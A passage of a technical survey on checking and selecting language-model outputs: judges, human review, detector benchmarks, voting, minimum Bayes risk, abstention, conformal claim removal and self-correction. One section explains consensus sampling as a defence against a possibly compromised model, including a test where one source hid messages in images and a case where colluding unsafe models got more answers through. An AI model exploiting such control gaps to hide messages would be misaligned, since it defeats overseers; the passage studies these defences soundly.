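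In one case, a coding assistant had instructions to keep passwords secret and never to mention that rule. It refused to reveal a password but quoted the rule as its reason. When asked whether the assistant had avoided disclosing its instructions, the judge wrongly said yes, apparently because the refusal was right.

Peng and colleagues had removed requirements that were subjective or impossible to check, so these scores are probably close to the best case. In *LexRubric* (2026), which covers open-ended legal tasks, a smaller judge agreed with experts on only 79% of requirements (a kappa of 0.59). The judge in *Rubricon* (2026) repeated its verdict on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs, but this measures consistency rather than accuracy.

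*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) warns that judges can confuse one criterion with another and that some setups force them to give a verdict when they are unsure. Putting one condition in each requirement and letting judges answer "cannot tell" reduce these problems. Adding more judges helps less than it might seem, because their mistakes are often correlated. Judges also can't make up for a missing requirement, so a letter could meet all three requirements above and still name the wrong museum.

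### Human review

Experts can miss many errors too. Huang and colleagues asked specialists with PhD-level training to check claims from AI reports in their own fields, and hid some claims with known answers among the rest. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. At least four in five of those claims contained a planted error, so the specialists must have accepted many false statements.

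The specialists' accuracy rose to 90.9% after three rounds in which they compared their verdicts with an AI checker's and read its evidence. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at the same claims again. In 2.8% of cases, the checkers misled a specialist into replacing a correct verdict with a wrong one. The exercise took over 400 expert hours for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim.

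Reviewers should therefore see both a verdict and the evidence behind it. Hiding some known errors in the material they review shows how many they miss.

### Comparing detectors on the same outputs

Studies of error detectors usually use different questions and models, so their results are hard to compare. *OpenHalDet*, by Li and colleagues, runs 16 detectors on the same outputs from 17 datasets. The table shows AUROCs for six of the detectors with Llama 3.1 8B. The first three compare five sampled answers, and the other three need only one answer.

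| Detector | Questions | Answers from documents | Mathematics | Code | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Token probabilities | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Asking the model about its answer | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
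| Classifier trained on hidden states (SAPLMA) | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.93 |

Token probabilities did about as well as comparing samples, with much less computation. Semantic entropy performed close to chance on mathematics, probably because two long solutions rarely entail each other even when they reach the same answer. The classifier did best, but it was trained on graded examples from the same datasets, which the other methods didn't need.

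The results also depend on the model. With Qwen3 14B, SelfCheckGPT's entailment version fell from 0.74 to 0.63 on questions and from 0.81 to 0.61 on mathematics. *Mycelium* (2026) notes that in general a detector's score reflects both the detector and the benchmark. In this case GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels, even for code that the researchers could have run.

*OpenHalDet* doesn't include a checker that searches for documents or runs tests. *SIRIN* (2026) provides a partial comparison, using answers that should follow from supplied documents. A small Qwen judge trained for the task reached an AUROC of 0.94 on questions, compared with 0.88 for the best classifier using hidden states. Without that training, the judge reached 0.76.

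### How many accepted outputs are still wrong

The error rate after verification depends on three numbers: the share of outputs that are wrong to begin with (e), the share of wrong outputs that the verifier rejects (d, its detection rate) and the share of right outputs that it rejects (f, its false-alarm rate). Among the accepted outputs,

share wrong = e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)].

Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs and 300 are wrong. Kong and colleagues' verifier rejects 85% of wrong proofs (d = 0.85) and 20.6% of correct ones (f = 0.206). It would accept 45 of the wrong proofs and 556 of the 700 correct ones, so 7.5% of the accepted proofs would be wrong. The 399 rejected proofs, 144 of them correct, would go to a reviewer.

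Proofs accepted by the same verifier are more likely to be wrong on harder problems, because more of the proofs it checks are wrong to begin with. If 10% of the proofs are wrong before verification, 2.1% of the accepted ones are wrong. If 90% are wrong before verification, 63% of the accepted ones are wrong.

Whether to use this verifier depends on the costs. Suppose each review costs €20 and reviewers make no mistakes. The permissive judge in the table has Claude Opus 4.8's rates from the full set of proofs. The last three columns show the total cost of reviews and accepted mistakes for three possible costs per mistake.

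| Policy | Wrong proofs accepted | Reviews | €30 per mistake | €100 per mistake | €1,000 per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 300 | 0 | €9,000 | €30,000 | €300,000 |
| Permissive judge | 186 | 139 | €8,360 | €21,380 | €188,780 |
| Trained verifier | 45 | 399 | €9,330 | €12,480 | €52,980 |
| Review everything | 0 | 1,000 | €20,000 | €20,000 | €20,000 |

The permissive judge is cheapest when a mistake costs €30, and the trained verifier when it costs €100. Reviewing everything is cheaper above about €267 per mistake, which is the cost of a review divided by the share of accepted proofs that are wrong (€20 / 0.075).

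These rates are imprecise because they were estimated from only 94 proofs. If the true detection rate were 75% instead of 85%, the verifier would accept 75 wrong proofs, and 11.9% of the accepted ones would be wrong. Reviewers also make mistakes. Even with an 85% detection rate, if they approved 10% of the wrong proofs sent to them, about 26 more wrong proofs would be accepted. Before relying on the calculation, a tester should measure all three rates on a hand-graded sample of the outputs that the system will actually produce.

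## Choosing or withholding an answer by agreement

Systems often have to pick one of several samples, or decline to answer, without a verifier. They can use agreement between the samples to decide. This doesn't help on questions where most samples share a mistake, but on many tasks it gives a better answer than picking a sample at random.

### Self-consistency voting

Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency voting in 2022 for problems that take several steps to solve. It works as follows:

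1. Prompt the model to write out its reasoning before its answer.
2. Sample several outputs at a temperature above 0.
3. Extract the final answer from each output, for example the number after "The answer is".
4. Return the most frequent answer, whatever reasoning led to it.

Voting over 40 sampled outputs raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B on school mathematics problems from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the output's probability under the model, adjusted for length, gave 74.1%. The weights made little difference because they were about equal for nearly all outputs.

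As the number of samples grows, the vote converges on the answer the model gives most often. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of answering a question correctly. If its wrong answers vary widely, a large enough vote will almost always be right. If its wrong answers are all the same, a vote of nine samples is right only 27% of the time, and a vote of 41 about 10%. More samples therefore help on some questions and hurt on others, and the average gain depends on the proportion of each.

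### Minimum Bayes risk selection

Voting needs answers that match exactly. Minimum Bayes risk selection, an older method from statistics and machine translation, instead returns the answer that is most similar on average to the other samples. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, write it in a general form:

chosen answer = the y in H that maximizes Σ_{e∈E} G(e, y).

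H is the set of candidates, E is the set of samples used as evidence, and G is a similarity measure. Most systems use the same samples for both H and E. If G is 1 when two final answers match and 0 otherwise, the formula reduces to self-consistency voting. According to *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025), the "consensus" results for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 also fit this exact-match form.

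The candidate answers and the evidence used to score them serve different purposes, so sampling them separately can work better. The evidence should represent everything the model tends to say, which favours ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1. The candidates only need to be good, which favours a lower temperature. If the similarity measure is slow to compute, a faster one can narrow down the candidates first.

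The choice of G matters a great deal. The table shows each museum answer's average similarity to the other four under two measures. The first is F1, the word-overlap score. The second is 1 if two answers give the same month and cause, and 0 otherwise.

| Answer | F1 | Same month and cause |
|---|---|---|
| A (March, flood damage) | 0.51 | 0.5 |
| B (March, flooding) | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| C (March, flood damage, works moved) | 0.42 | 0.5 |
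| D (May, flood damage) | 0.45 | 0 |
| E (no closure) | 0.15 | 0 |

Word overlap ranks A first and D second, although D gives a different month. B agrees with A but ranks fourth because of its wording. If the model had not produced A, C would have beaten D by only 0.314 to 0.311. So small differences in phrasing can change which month this method returns.

The same problem occurs in translation. Bertsch and colleagues cite a study in which selection with COMET, a neural measure of translation quality, caused more errors in names and numbers because COMET is not sensitive enough to them. Selection with BLEU favours short sentences. The similarity measure's weaknesses affect which answer is selected, so a tester should choose a measure that is sensitive to the details that matter to users.

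### Using a judge to compare the samples

Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, used a judge model as the similarity measure. Judges tend to grade more accurately with a reference answer, but a new prompt has none. The researchers therefore had the judge grade each candidate from 1 to 5 several times, using a different sample as the reference each time, and returned the candidate with the highest average grade.

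Five Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters each generated 30 candidates for each of the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of varied instructions. GPT-4o compared each selected answer with one from GPT-4. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the selected answer won, adjusted for length. The table shows how each method changed the average win rate relative to greedy decoding.

| Selection method | Change in points |
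|---|---|
| Judge grades each candidate against the other samples | +3.6 |
| Judge grades each candidate without a reference | +1.7 |
| Average BERTScore with the other samples | +1.5 |
| Average ROUGE with the other samples | +1.3 |
| Average embedding similarity to the other samples | −1.4 |
| Longest candidate | −3.5 |

Using the same judge to compare the samples with each other roughly doubled the gain. The improvement was largest for writing tasks and smaller for mathematics and code. These scores reflect another model's preferences, so they are only indirect evidence that the selected answers were more accurate.

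The method takes a lot of compute, since grading 30 candidates against each other requires 870 judge calls per prompt. Only one model was tested with different numbers of candidates, and its gains levelled off at about 20, which requires 380 calls. Raising the temperature improved results up to about 1.0, but above that they got much worse.

### Compromises between different kinds of answer

Choosing the answer with the highest average similarity to the others can favour a mixture of different kinds of answer over a good example of any one kind. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) gives the example of a customer whose router keeps losing its connection. The prompt tells the model to reply with either steps for fixing the router or a draft email asking for a replacement, but not both. Selecting by average similarity returns a reply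 that combines some steps with a line for the email, because that reply has something in common with both kinds of reply.

To measure the problem, they had a model write 25 responses of each of several kinds to each of 3,000 prompts. For some prompts, the kinds were a sentence, a paragraph, a list and a table. They then checked whether the response the method selected from the full set was also the one it would have selected from responses of the same kind. The two matched in only 36% of cases with BERTScore as the similarity measure, and in 48% with BLEURT, another neural measure.

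Grouping the responses first and selecting within the largest group raised these figures by 37 and 28 points. Ignoring any similarity below a cutoff, a simpler remedy, raised them by 12 and 6 points. The cutoff also raised the win rate against GPT-4o from 76% to 90% on the first questions of MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations. But it slightly lowered the win rate on the follow-up questions and on AlpacaEval, and a 14-point gain on 80 questions is only 11 answers. The test with labelled groups is better evidence that grouping helps.

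For answers with a simple structure, the best choice may be one that no sample contains. Suppose three samples give the number of works the museum moved as 190, 200 and 240. Their mean, 210, has the smallest average squared error. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) computes such answers directly and reports that they outperform answers chosen from the samples. Nobody has an equivalent formula for averaging ordinary prose.

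### Universal self-consistency

Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, have the model compare all the samples in a single call. The program puts the samples into one prompt, asks the model to select "the most consistent response based on majority consensus", and returns the one it selects.

Choosing an answer by agreement can work even when no two answers match. If each sample lists several names, for example, the model can choose the list whose names appear most often in the others.

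The next table shows the percentage of correct answers, or of truthful answers for TruthfulQA, with eight samples per question. Every row uses PaLM 2 except the one for database queries, which uses GPT-3.5. For database queries, voting means running the sampled queries and returning one that gives the most common result.

| Task | Greedy | Random sample | Voting | Universal self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
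| School mathematics | 85.7 | 82.9 | 90.4 | 90.2 |
| Competition mathematics | 30.8 | 28.0 | 37.9 | 37.4 |
| Database queries | 42.4 | 41.9 | 45.6 | 45.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 62.1 | 62.9 | – | 67.7 |

The method nearly matched voting without extracting any answers or running any code. Shuffling the samples changed the results by only a few tenths of a point. But accuracy on school mathematics fell when the number of samples rose from 8 to 16, and summaries of television episodes stopped improving after 5 samples. The researchers suggest this is because models have trouble with long prompts and don't count reliably.

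The instruction also affects which summary the model selects. When Chen and colleagues asked the model to select the most detailed summary instead of the most consistent one, the ROUGE-1 score for government reports rose from 40.2 to 42.4. But longer summaries may just share more words with the reference text, so a higher score after selection is not necessarily due to agreement.

Byerly and Khashabi (2024), in *Self-Consistency Falls Short!*, got much worse results with long source texts. They tested eight models on seven datasets, using voting for multiple-choice questions and a version of universal self-consistency for the rest. Only 3 of the 56 combinations of model and dataset improved significantly over greedy decoding. ROUGE scores fell significantly in 19 of the 24 summarization tests. Byerly and Khashabi attribute this to position bias, a tendency to rely too much on certain parts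 of the text. All the samples then miss the same passages, so comparing them can't recover the missing information.

Two details of the experiment may have made selection look worse. The researchers drew the samples at a temperature of 1.0, where single answers are often worse than greedy ones, and they asked GPT-4o for the best response instead of the most consistent one. Chen and colleagues sampled at 0.6 and saw a gain on the same government reports. Even so, anyone selecting among summaries of long documents should first test whether the extra samples improve on a single greedy answer.

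### Embedding-based agreement

Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026), in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, replace the judge with embeddings. Their method, which they published in June 2026, has four steps:

1. Sample several answers and compute an embedding for each.
2. Merge the closest answers into clusters, then merge the closest clusters, and so on until only one is left.
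3. Go back to the stage at which the clusters were most compact and best separated.
4. Take the largest cluster and return the answer nearest to its centre.

They compared it with universal self-consistency and with self-certainty, which returns the answer whose tokens the model was most confident about. The tasks were writing short programs (HumanEval), competition mathematics (MATH500) and summarizing news articles. They drew 512 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.7, then repeatedly picked random subsets of up to 256 answers.

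The table gives percentage accuracy for code and mathematics, and ROUGE-1 scores for summaries. The first figure in each pair is for 8 samples. The second is for 256, or for the number in brackets where the universal self-consistency prompt became too long.

| Model and task | Random choice | Embedding agreement | Universal self-consistency | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 66.0 | 68.7, 70.1 | 70.0, 67.5 (128) | 67.8, 67.7 |
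| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 52.8 | 60.0, 63.9 | 59.7, 60.0 (16) | 54.9, 51.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, summaries | 29.2 | 29.6, 30.0 | 28.4, 28.6 | 29.6, 29.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, code | 83.5 | 86.2, 88.1 | 84.2, 84.0 (64) | 84.8, 84.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, mathematics | 84.5 | 87.8, 89.9 | 88.3 (8 only) | 87.1, 86.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, summaries | 27.8 | 27.9, 28.2 | 27.5, 27.7 | 27.8, 27.7 |

Universal self-consistency did slightly better than embeddings on Llama's code and Qwen's mathematics with eight samples, but embeddings clearly did best with more samples. The gain over a random choice was about 4 to 5 points for code but less than 1 point for summaries. The paper mentions gains of up to 17 points for mathematics, but the full results show about 12 when the method compared complete answers and about 16 when the researchers extracted the final answers first.

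More samples hurt the other methods in several cases. Universal self-consistency fell from 70.0% to 67.5% on Llama's code. Self-certainty fell from 55.0% with 16 samples to 51.7% with 256 on Llama's mathematics, which is worse than choosing at random. A larger pool is probably more likely to contain a wrong answer with unusually high confidence. On Llama 70B's code, where a random choice was 79.9% accurate, embedding agreement reached 82.1% with 64 samples but fell to 80.6% with 256. It didn't fall with a different embedding model.

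An answer's position among the embeddings is clearly related to whether it is correct. Choosing the answer farthest from the centre of all 256 samples lowered Llama's accuracy on mathematics to 30%. Choosing the nearest gave 63.9%, the same as the full method, so clustering added nothing for Llama. For Qwen, however, choosing the nearest gave 85.3%, compared with 89.9% with clustering.

These results look better than those on AlpacaEval, where using embeddings caused a loss of 1.4 points. The newer study scored code and mathematics for correctness, while AlpacaEval measures preference between fluent answers. Wu, Fernandes and colleagues suspect that embeddings miss the small differences that matter when comparing fluent answers.

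Exact comparison is still the better choice where it is possible. On the same Llama mathematics answers, ordinary voting on the final answers reached 71.9% with 256 samples, 8 points more than embedding agreement on complete answers. For programs, a tester can run the code and choose from the largest group with the same outputs, which requires neither embeddings nor a judge. Embeddings are reasonable for prose when a judge would cost too much. Eight to twenty samples are enough to start with, and a tester should check on graded examples that a larger number helps.

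### When to withhold an answer

All these methods return an answer, even if every sample is different. An abstention rule withholds the answer if agreement falls below a minimum. If the museum system requires 80% of the samples to give the same month and cause, it will withhold March, which only three of the five give. Chejarla's requirement that three different calls agree is also an abstention rule.

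The right threshold depends on the value of a right answer, b, and the cost of a wrong one, c. If an answer has a probability p of being right, returning it is worthwhile when pb exceeds (1 − p)c, which means

p > c / (b + c).

If a wrong answer loses four times as many points as a right answer gains, the system should answer only when the probability that its answer is correct is above 0.8. The tester first has to estimate that probability from graded questions, because the share of samples that agree is a poorly calibrated measure of it.

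A tester can also start from a maximum error rate. Suppose the limit is 5%, and 300 graded answers pass a proposed threshold. If at most 8 of them are wrong, the tester can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 5%. Nine wrong answers would be too many for that confidence, even though the observed error rate would be only 3%. Trying many thresholds and keeping the most convenient one would invalidate this calculation. It remains valid if the tester lists the thresholds in advance, starts with the strictest and stops at the first that fails.

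*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) gives fact-checking judge models an alternative to abstaining at once. If the judge's uncertainty is above a calibrated threshold, the system searches for evidence. One way to measure this uncertainty is to ask the judge several times and see how consistent its verdicts are.

Error-rate guarantees hold only for questions similar to those that were graded, and only on average. A system that gets 5% of questions wrong overall might still get 20% wrong on one subject.

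### Consensus sampling

None of these rules is safe if one of the models might be compromised. A harmful output can look normal, and long outputs from different models almost never match word for word, so there may be no matching answers to count. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) solves the matching problem by using the probability each model assigns to a candidate output. If several models were reasonably likely to produce the same text, returning it is justified even if the model that wrote it is untrustworthy.

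Their algorithm takes k models, of which the user assumes that at least s are safe, without knowing which.

1. Pick one of the models at random and sample a candidate from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to the candidate.
3. Accept the candidate with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest values divided by the average of all k.
4. If the candidate fails, start again. After R failures, abstain.

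Suppose three models, two of them assumed safe, give a candidate probabilities of 0.04, 0.03 and 0.50. The average of the two smallest is 0.035 and the average of all three is 0.19, so the algorithm accepts the candidate with probability 0.035/0.19 = 0.18. This is low because one model gives the text a far higher probability than the others do, which is suspicious. If that model had given it 0.05 instead, the acceptance probability would have been 0.035/0.04 = 0.88. Real texts have far smaller probabilities, but acceptance depends only on the ratio of the two averages.

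The risk bound follows from this ratio. In any round, the algorithm samples a given text with a probability equal to the average of all k values. Multiplying by the chance of acceptance leaves the average of the s smallest values, which can't exceed the average over the safe models. An untrusted model therefore can't make any text more likely in that round than the safe models do on average. Over R rounds, for any set U of unsafe outputs,

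P(output is in U) ≤ R × (average probability of U under the s safest models).

If two safe models each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing something harmful, then with R = 10 the chance of a harmful output is at most one in 100,000. Nobody has to define what is harmful or identify the safe models. The bound applies to a single prompt, so the risk accumulates over repeated use.

Consensus sampling protects against outputs that safe models rarely produce, but not against errors they share, so the bound is much less useful for ordinary factual mistakes. If each safe model has a 60% chance of dating the museum's closure to March, the bound is at least 60% even with one round.

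### How often it abstains

The probability of abstaining after R rounds is (1 − Z)^R, where Z is the chance that a single round succeeds. Z depends on how much the models overlap. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the smaller of the two probabilities they assign to each. If one model answers March with probability 0.8 and May with 0.2, and another answers March with 0.6 and May with 0.4, their overlap is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8.

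If more than half of the models are safe, Z is at least the safe models' overlap divided by s. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, Z is at least 0.1. The algorithm then abstains at most 35% of the time with 10 rounds and 4% with 30. More rounds reduce abstentions but raise the risk bound in proportion. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method can improve on both the abstention rate and the worst-case risk for the same set of models.

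They also ran a small test with 30 image prompts and three sources, one of which hid a message in its images.

| Method | Abstained | Returned an image with a hidden message |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a source at random | 0% | 33% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 1 | 37% | 0% |
| R = 2 | 23% | 0% |
| R = 3 | 10% | 0% |
| R = 4 | 0% | 0% |

Because the test used only 30 prompts, the true rate of hidden messages could still be as high as 12%. The test was also easy, because the two ordinary sources were the same image model, so they overlapped completely, and the third source gave their images a probability of zero. By the formula, each round should succeed half the time, giving abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%, and the observed rates were roughly the same. The test confirms that the algorithm works as designed but doesn't show how well it would work with models from different developers.

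### Little overlap on long text

Two safe models can overlap very little on long outputs. Suppose a text involves a series of independent choices between two equally good wordings, and one model picks the first wording 70% of the time while the other model picks it 30% of the time. Their overlap is 0.6 for one choice, 0.05 for 21 choices and about 0.00003 for 101. With an overlap of 0.00003 and three models, two of them safe, it would take over 50,000 rounds to guarantee a 50% chance of an answer, and the risk bound would be 50,000 times the risk of the safe models.

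Real texts may be less extreme, because a model that has started with one convention tends to keep to it. However, Kalai and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which language models had little overlap even when researchers had trained them in the same way. They call this a crucial limitation and suggest several ways around it:

- **Shorter answers.** Models overlap more on yes-or-no decisions, chemical formulas and the names of people or places.
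- **A small trusted model.** Several large models each write a short hint, and the same small model writes an answer from each hint. The large models can also check the finished answers.
- **Training.** Developers could train large models to stay close to the small model's outputs while meeting other requirements.
- **A looser test.** Multiplying the acceptance probability by a constant, up to a maximum of 1, makes abstention much rarer but raises the risk bound by the same factor.

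The first suggestion is practical now, but voting already works well on short answers, so its main benefit would be protection against a compromised model. The small model is the most promising idea for long text, since similar hints should lead to similar probabilities. However, its limited ability would restrict the quality of the answers, and every answer would share its mistakes. The aims also conflict, because models that differ more are less likely to fail together but also overlap less. Kalai and colleagues haven't tested any of these proposals on language models.

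The algorithm also needs the probability that each model assigns to text that another model wrote. People who run their own models can calculate these probabilities, but many commercial services don't provide them.

### A variant that never abstains

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes "reliable consensus sampling", which always returns an answer. It runs the same R rounds but keeps the rejected candidates. If every candidate is rejected, it takes up to s candidates with the highest acceptance probabilities. For each of these, it adds up the k − s largest probabilities the models gave it, then returns the candidate with the highest total.

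The risk bound then has an additional term:

risk ≤ R × (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)^R × (risk of the fallback answer).

The second term shrinks as R grows, so the paper treats it as negligible. But when overlap is low, which is exactly when ordinary consensus sampling abstains, (1 − Z)^R is close to 1 and the bound guarantees almost nothing.

The fallback can also favour the wrong candidate. If R = 2 and both candidates from the earlier example fail, the variant returns the suspicious one, because its largest probability is 0.50 and the other's is 0.05.

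The paper's experiments simulated the unsafe models and counted how many answers came from safe ones. With safe models in the majority, the results per 100 prompts were as follows:

| Method | Answers from safe models | Answers from unsafe models | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus sampling | 20 | 8 | 72 |
| Reliable consensus sampling | 83 | 17 | 0 |

The variant gave four times as many answers from safe models, and the share from unsafe models fell from 28% to 17%. But the number of answers from unsafe models more than doubled. When the unsafe models worked together, the number of their answers rose from about 16 to 32 per 100 prompts.

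The variant could suit a task where any answer is better than none and mistakes do little harm. Abstaining and passing the prompt to a person is safer when a single bad output could do serious damage.

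## Repairing inconsistent outputs and training for consistency

Choosing among samples does not change their text, so the chosen answer about the museum may still give the right cause but the wrong month. Repair changes the text, while training changes the model so that later answers agree more often.

### Revising a draft with separate questions

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a model check its own draft in four steps:

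1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions about the facts in it, such as "When did the museum's east wing close?"
3. It answers each question in a new prompt that doesn't contain the draft.
4. It compares these answers with the draft and writes a corrected version.

The method relies on short questions being easier to answer correctly than long ones. When Llama 65B listed people of a given profession born in a given city, about 17% of the names were right, but it answered about 70% of the separate questions about individual names correctly. Hiding the draft matters because a model tends to repeat its own mistake when the mistake is in the prompt. On biographies, an automatic checker found support for 55.9% of the facts in the drafts. This share rose to 60.8% when the model wrote and answered the questions in one prompt, to 63.7% with a separate prompt for each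 question, and to 71.4% with additional prompts for the comparison in step 4.

The revised biographies were also shorter, with 12.3 facts on average instead of 16.6. Multiplying these averages by the shares above shows that wrong facts fell from roughly 7.3 to 3.5 per biography and right ones from roughly 9.3 to 8.8. In the lists of names, wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68 per answer, but right ones also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38, a loss of over a third.

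The same model answers all the checking questions, so an error it makes consistently goes undetected. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes this criticism and combines the checking questions with document search. In the original tests of the checking method, a search-based system already did better than it on very rare facts.

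### Removing claims until a guarantee holds

In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) remove doubtful claims instead of correcting them, using graded answers to decide how many to remove. The user chooses a tolerated failure rate, α. If α is 0.2, at least 80% of the edited answers should contain no false claims.

1. Collect n questions like those the system will face. Have the model answer them, and split each answer into claims.
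2. Score every claim, for example by the share of extra samples that support it, and have people mark each claim true or false.
3. For each answer, record the highest score of any false claim, or 0 if there are none. Removing every claim at or below that score would leave only true ones.
4. Sort the n recorded scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
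5. In each new answer, remove every claim that scores at or below the threshold, and have a model turn the remaining claims back into prose.

Suppose a tester has graded nine answers to questions about museums, and the recorded scores are 0, 0, 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75. With α = 0.2, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth-lowest score, 0.5. In answer C, the claim about flood damage had a support score of 0.75, the March date had 0.5, and the claim about 200 moved works had 0. Only the first is above the threshold, so the edited answer is "The east wing closed because of flood damage."

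The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new question comes from the same source as the nine graded ones, the recorded score for its answer is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. That score therefore has at least an 8 in 10 chance of being no higher than the eighth-lowest graded score, and when it is, the threshold removes every false claim.

A stricter target needs more data. With α = 0.1, the threshold is 0.75, which removes all of C. With α = 0.05, k is 10, but there are only nine scores, so the system would have to remove everything. A 5% target needs at least 19 graded answers.

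Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three datasets. They scored claims by how often they recurred in five extra samples. On biographies, the share of answers without a false claim rose from under a third to about 80%, but the method removed around half the claims. On real Google queries, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 percentage points. On mathematics problems, removing only about 10% of the claims produced a similar gain.

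The guarantee leaves out several things a user might expect from it:

- **Completeness.** An empty answer contains no false claims. The edited version of C meets the target but no longer says when the wing closed.
- **Individual answers and subjects.** Like the error limits for abstention, the 80% is only an average, so some subjects may do much worse. It also averages over possible calibration sets. When Mohri and Hashimoto calibrated on half of each dataset, the share actually achieved varied with a standard deviation of about 9 points.
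- **Changed conditions.** *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) points out that new phrasing in the queries, a different model or a different claim splitter can break the assumption behind the ranking argument.
- **Faulty grading and rewriting.** "True" means whatever the graders accepted, and the model in step 5 must not add or drop a claim.

Later methods address two of these problems. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) gives a guarantee within each group of questions as well as on average. This requires graded answers from every group. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) deals with arguments, where removing one step can leave later steps unsupported. It keeps only sets of claims that still make sense together.

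### Merging claims from several samples

Merging samples can add true details that one sample missed, whereas removing claims can only shorten an answer. In Atomic Self-Consistency, Thirukovalluru, Huang and Dhingra (2024) split several samples into small parts, group the parts that match and drop groups with too little support. A model then writes one answer from the remaining groups. They report that this outperforms universal self-consistency, which returns a single existing sample, on four question-answering datasets.

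Suppose three samples list the galleries that have reopened as 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 1 and 3. Each gallery appears in two of the three samples, so the merged list is 1, 2 and 3, which no sample contains. But with the five museum answers, merging the claims that at least three support gives "It closed in March because of flood damage", which repeats the majority's answer, including its mistake.

Merging can also produce an answer that contradicts itself even when no sample does:

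| | Did the museum flood? | Does every flood close the wing? | Did the wing close? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sample 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Sample 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A merged answer therefore needs a check for contradictions before anyone uses it.

### Choosing the least contradictory set of answers

ConCoRD (Mitchell et al., 2022) resolves contradictions between a model's answers to related questions. The model generates several candidate answers to each question, with probabilities, and an entailment model checks which candidates contradict or imply each other. A solver then picks one answer per question, favoring probable answers that violate few of these relations. This is a weighted MaxSAT problem, in which the goal is to maximize the total weight of the logical conditions satisfied.

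Suppose a model dates the wing's closure to March with probability 0.6 and to May with probability 0.4. Asked separately whether visitors could enter the wing in April, it answers "yes" with probability 0.9. If the wing stayed closed once it shut, the two most probable answers, "March" and "yes", contradict each other. The compatible pairs are "May" and "yes", with a combined probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and "March" and "no", with 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. If the penalty for a contradiction is large enough, the solver changes "March" to "May".

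The repair introduces a second error when the model gives its wrong answer a higher probability than its correct one. If it gives "March" a probability of 0.95, the combination of "March" and "no" wins by 0.095 to 0.045, and the solver replaces the correct answer about April with a wrong one.

Mitchell and colleagues reported gains in both consistency and accuracy, including 5 points of accuracy for a model that answers questions about images, though their models were small by current standards. The consistent replacement forecasts that Paleka and colleagues computed didn't reliably improve accuracy. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024) later trained the logical rules into the model, which avoids running a solver for every batch of questions but requires someone to supply facts and rules beforehand.

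### Whether models can correct themselves

Chain-of-Verification suggests that a model can find its own mistakes. Jie Huang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for reasoning problems in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). They asked models to review and revise their answers without outside feedback. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. They also found that some earlier studies that reported success had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, which a real user can't do.

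These results are compatible. Saying where one politician was born is easier than listing politicians born in New York, so checking each name on the list adds information. But checking a chain of reasoning may be as hard as producing it, and a request to review it can itself suggest that something is wrong.

Training has since improved models' ability to correct themselves. Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that Gemini 1.5 Flash lost 11.2 points on competition mathematics when it revised its first attempt. After reinforcement learning aimed at self-correction, it gained 4.4 points. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that its R1 models learned to go back over earlier steps when training rewarded only correct final answers. Both methods used correct answers as feedback during training, so neither shows that a model can learn to correct itself without outside information.

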